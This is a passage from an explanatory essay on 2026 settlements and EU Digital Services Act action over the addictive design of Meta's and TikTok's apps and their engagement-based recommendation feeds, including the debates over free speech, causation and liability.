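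Meta also agreed to change Facebook and Instagram for people under 18. Shahid (2026) lists the changes in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, including a default limit of two hours a day, which teenagers can't change without a parent. The apps will be blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. and won't send push notifications while school is in session, and teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalised. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance, but the public is unlikely to see the data. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that infinite scroll will stay. Béjar told them that the settlement "addresses but does not solve very significant problems".

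About $5.3 billion of Meta's settlement with state attorneys general depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar changes and paying similar sums (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). If they agree, Meta will also lengthen the night-time block and tighten the daily limit. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors.

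The clause protects Meta's share of teenagers' attention, but it could also protect teenagers. If they lose access to Instagram at midnight and open YouTube instead, Meta loses viewing time and they get no more sleep.

TikTok settled with Alabama a month later for $116.2 million and will pay another $183.8 million if enough other states join. Keller considers TikTok's product commitments weak compared with Meta's.

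### Europe's case against TikTok's feed

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), very large platforms must assess the risks their systems create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover for failing to do so, and it doesn't have to prove that a design injured a particular person.

In February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design, including infinite scroll, could push people into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the Commission's account "categorically false". Fines under the EU's Digital Services Act can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide sales. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of as much as $186 billion in 2025, and 6%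 of that would be about $11 billion.

The European Commission issued findings about minors' accounts in July and separate preliminary findings about TikTok's recommender on 6 November. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which TikTok recommends more of a kind of video the more a person interacts with it, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

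Officials said they had deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day". They were concerned about people watching hundreds or thousands of these videos in a row, though a single one may be harmless. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that they analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents and data.

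The Commission concluded that TikTok's efforts to vary the feed were ineffective, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that pressing "Not interested" stopped working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues' audit found the button somewhat more effective, though the rejected topic often returned if a viewer watched videos on it again. Outsiders can't easily compare the two results, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

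EU regulators want TikTok to base recommendations more on what people explicitly say they want and less on signals such as how long they watch. Officials described the case as "addressing a business model" and as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives people direct control over what they see (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*). The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission decides. Dittmer criticises the DSA for slow enforcement and for leaving regulators to prove a breach without clear standards. She wants Europe to go further and require companies to show that their designs are safe.

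Article 38 of the DSA already applies directly to ranking. It requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's interests and behaviour. Platforms can still make the personalised feed the default. They can also still optimise for watch time without profiling, since they could show everyone the videos with the highest average viewing time.

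### Is design a form of speech?

Critics of the Los Angeles verdict argue that a platform's design does nothing without the videos it delivers. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick writes that if every video on Instagram showed paint drying, nobody would be addicted, even with infinite scroll and autoplay. He adds that if every way of presenting posts counts as design, Section 230 protects almost nothing, and even a small forum that sorts posts by date could be sued. He quotes the legal scholar Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design and publishing "illusory".

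The trial judge still distinguished design from content, ruling that the claims concerned "product design and other non-speech issues". The paint example shows that design needs content to cause harm. But a loudspeaker can also damage hearing only when it plays something, and a limit on its volume would apply equally to every song. A ban on autoplay for children would likewise apply equally to every video.

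This reply is weaker for recommendations, because choosing the next video involves judging the videos. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. It left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour have the same protection. If they do not, a ranker that maximised only predicted minutes watched would be among the least likely to be protected. YouTube's demotion of borderline videos looks more like an editor's decision, so a platform that adds its own quality standards may also strengthen its claim to free-speech protection.

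Settlements let both sides avoid the constitutional question. Keller argues that states are using them to get restrictions that would be unconstitutional as laws, without giving the people affected, including children, a chance to object. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports similar concerns, but also quotes a lawyer at the advocacy group Common Sense Media who welcomed the time limits and safer defaults. Meta is free to accept limits on its own speech, but the terms also affect users who had no part in the negotiations, such as a 17-year-old who wants to watch the news at midnight.

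### Did the design cause the harm?

Nobody can compare K.G.M. with the same person growing up without YouTube. Unhappy teenagers may watch more because they are unhappy, and the experiments in which people gave up Facebook or Instagram found only small average improvements in mood.

Civil courts require less certainty than researchers do. K.G.M. had to persuade the jury that the companies' negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm, though not necessarily the only one. A small average effect can also include serious harm to some people. The Facebook experiment's average gain of 0.06 standard deviations could have come from 6% of people gaining a full standard deviation and the rest gaining nothing, or from everyone gaining a little. The average therefore doesn't show what happened to any one plaintiff.

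Companies may have better evidence. According to an internal review that Bloomberg reported, TikTok made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. Martin writes that the group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death alone can't show what difference the changes would have made. But if TikTok chose the group at random, comparing its members' wellbeing with other users' could show whether the changes helped.

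### Can a court choose a better objective?

Judges and jurors are poorly placed to set the weights in a ranking formula, and researchers who study viewer welfare disagree about what the weights should be. Damages make harm more expensive for the company and leave it to decide what to change, so the court doesn't have to set the weights itself.

A company may decide to pay damages rather than change its design. Suppose a new ranking adds $50 million a year in revenue and leads to 20 successful lawsuits at $1.8 million each. The damages come to $36 million, so the ranking is still profitable. Damages also do little about harms too small to sue over, such as an adult's regret at losing an hour of sleep.

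Liability could discourage companies from studying their viewers. YouTube based its argument against punitive damages on what it believed, and a company that never investigates whether its product harms people has less knowledge of harm to explain to a jury. The DSA counters this by requiring risk assessments. The Commission says TikTok identified some of the problems in its own assessments but didn't analyse them properly.

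### Features or the business goal?

Most of these actions do not change the platform's objective. Under a two-hour limit, a teenager who used to watch for 200 minutes a day has to stop at 120, unless a parent changes the setting. But the platform still earns more if it can persuade someone who watches for 40 minutes to watch for 110, and within the limit it can rank videos as before. Turning off autoplay or notifications also removes one way of increasing watch time without making each minute less valuable to the platform.

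Viewers who opt for a feed without personalisation get a different ranking, but they may lose good recommendations as well as tempting ones. Few viewers may switch if the personalised feed remains the default.

The Commission's November case goes furthest, because it concerns the signals that TikTok uses to rank videos. But TikTok could comply without changing much. Few viewers state their wishes, so TikTok would probably predict other viewers' wishes from their clicks and watch time. Its advertising business would also still give it a reason to prefer whichever interpretation of viewers' wishes kept them watching.

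In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. Its effect would depend heavily on how "solely" is interpreted. Under a literal reading, a platform could comply by giving predicted minutes a weight of 0.99 and survey answers 0.01, with almost no change to its ranking. To prevent that, regulators would need to set a minimum weight for other signals or test how much the feed changes when viewers say what they want.
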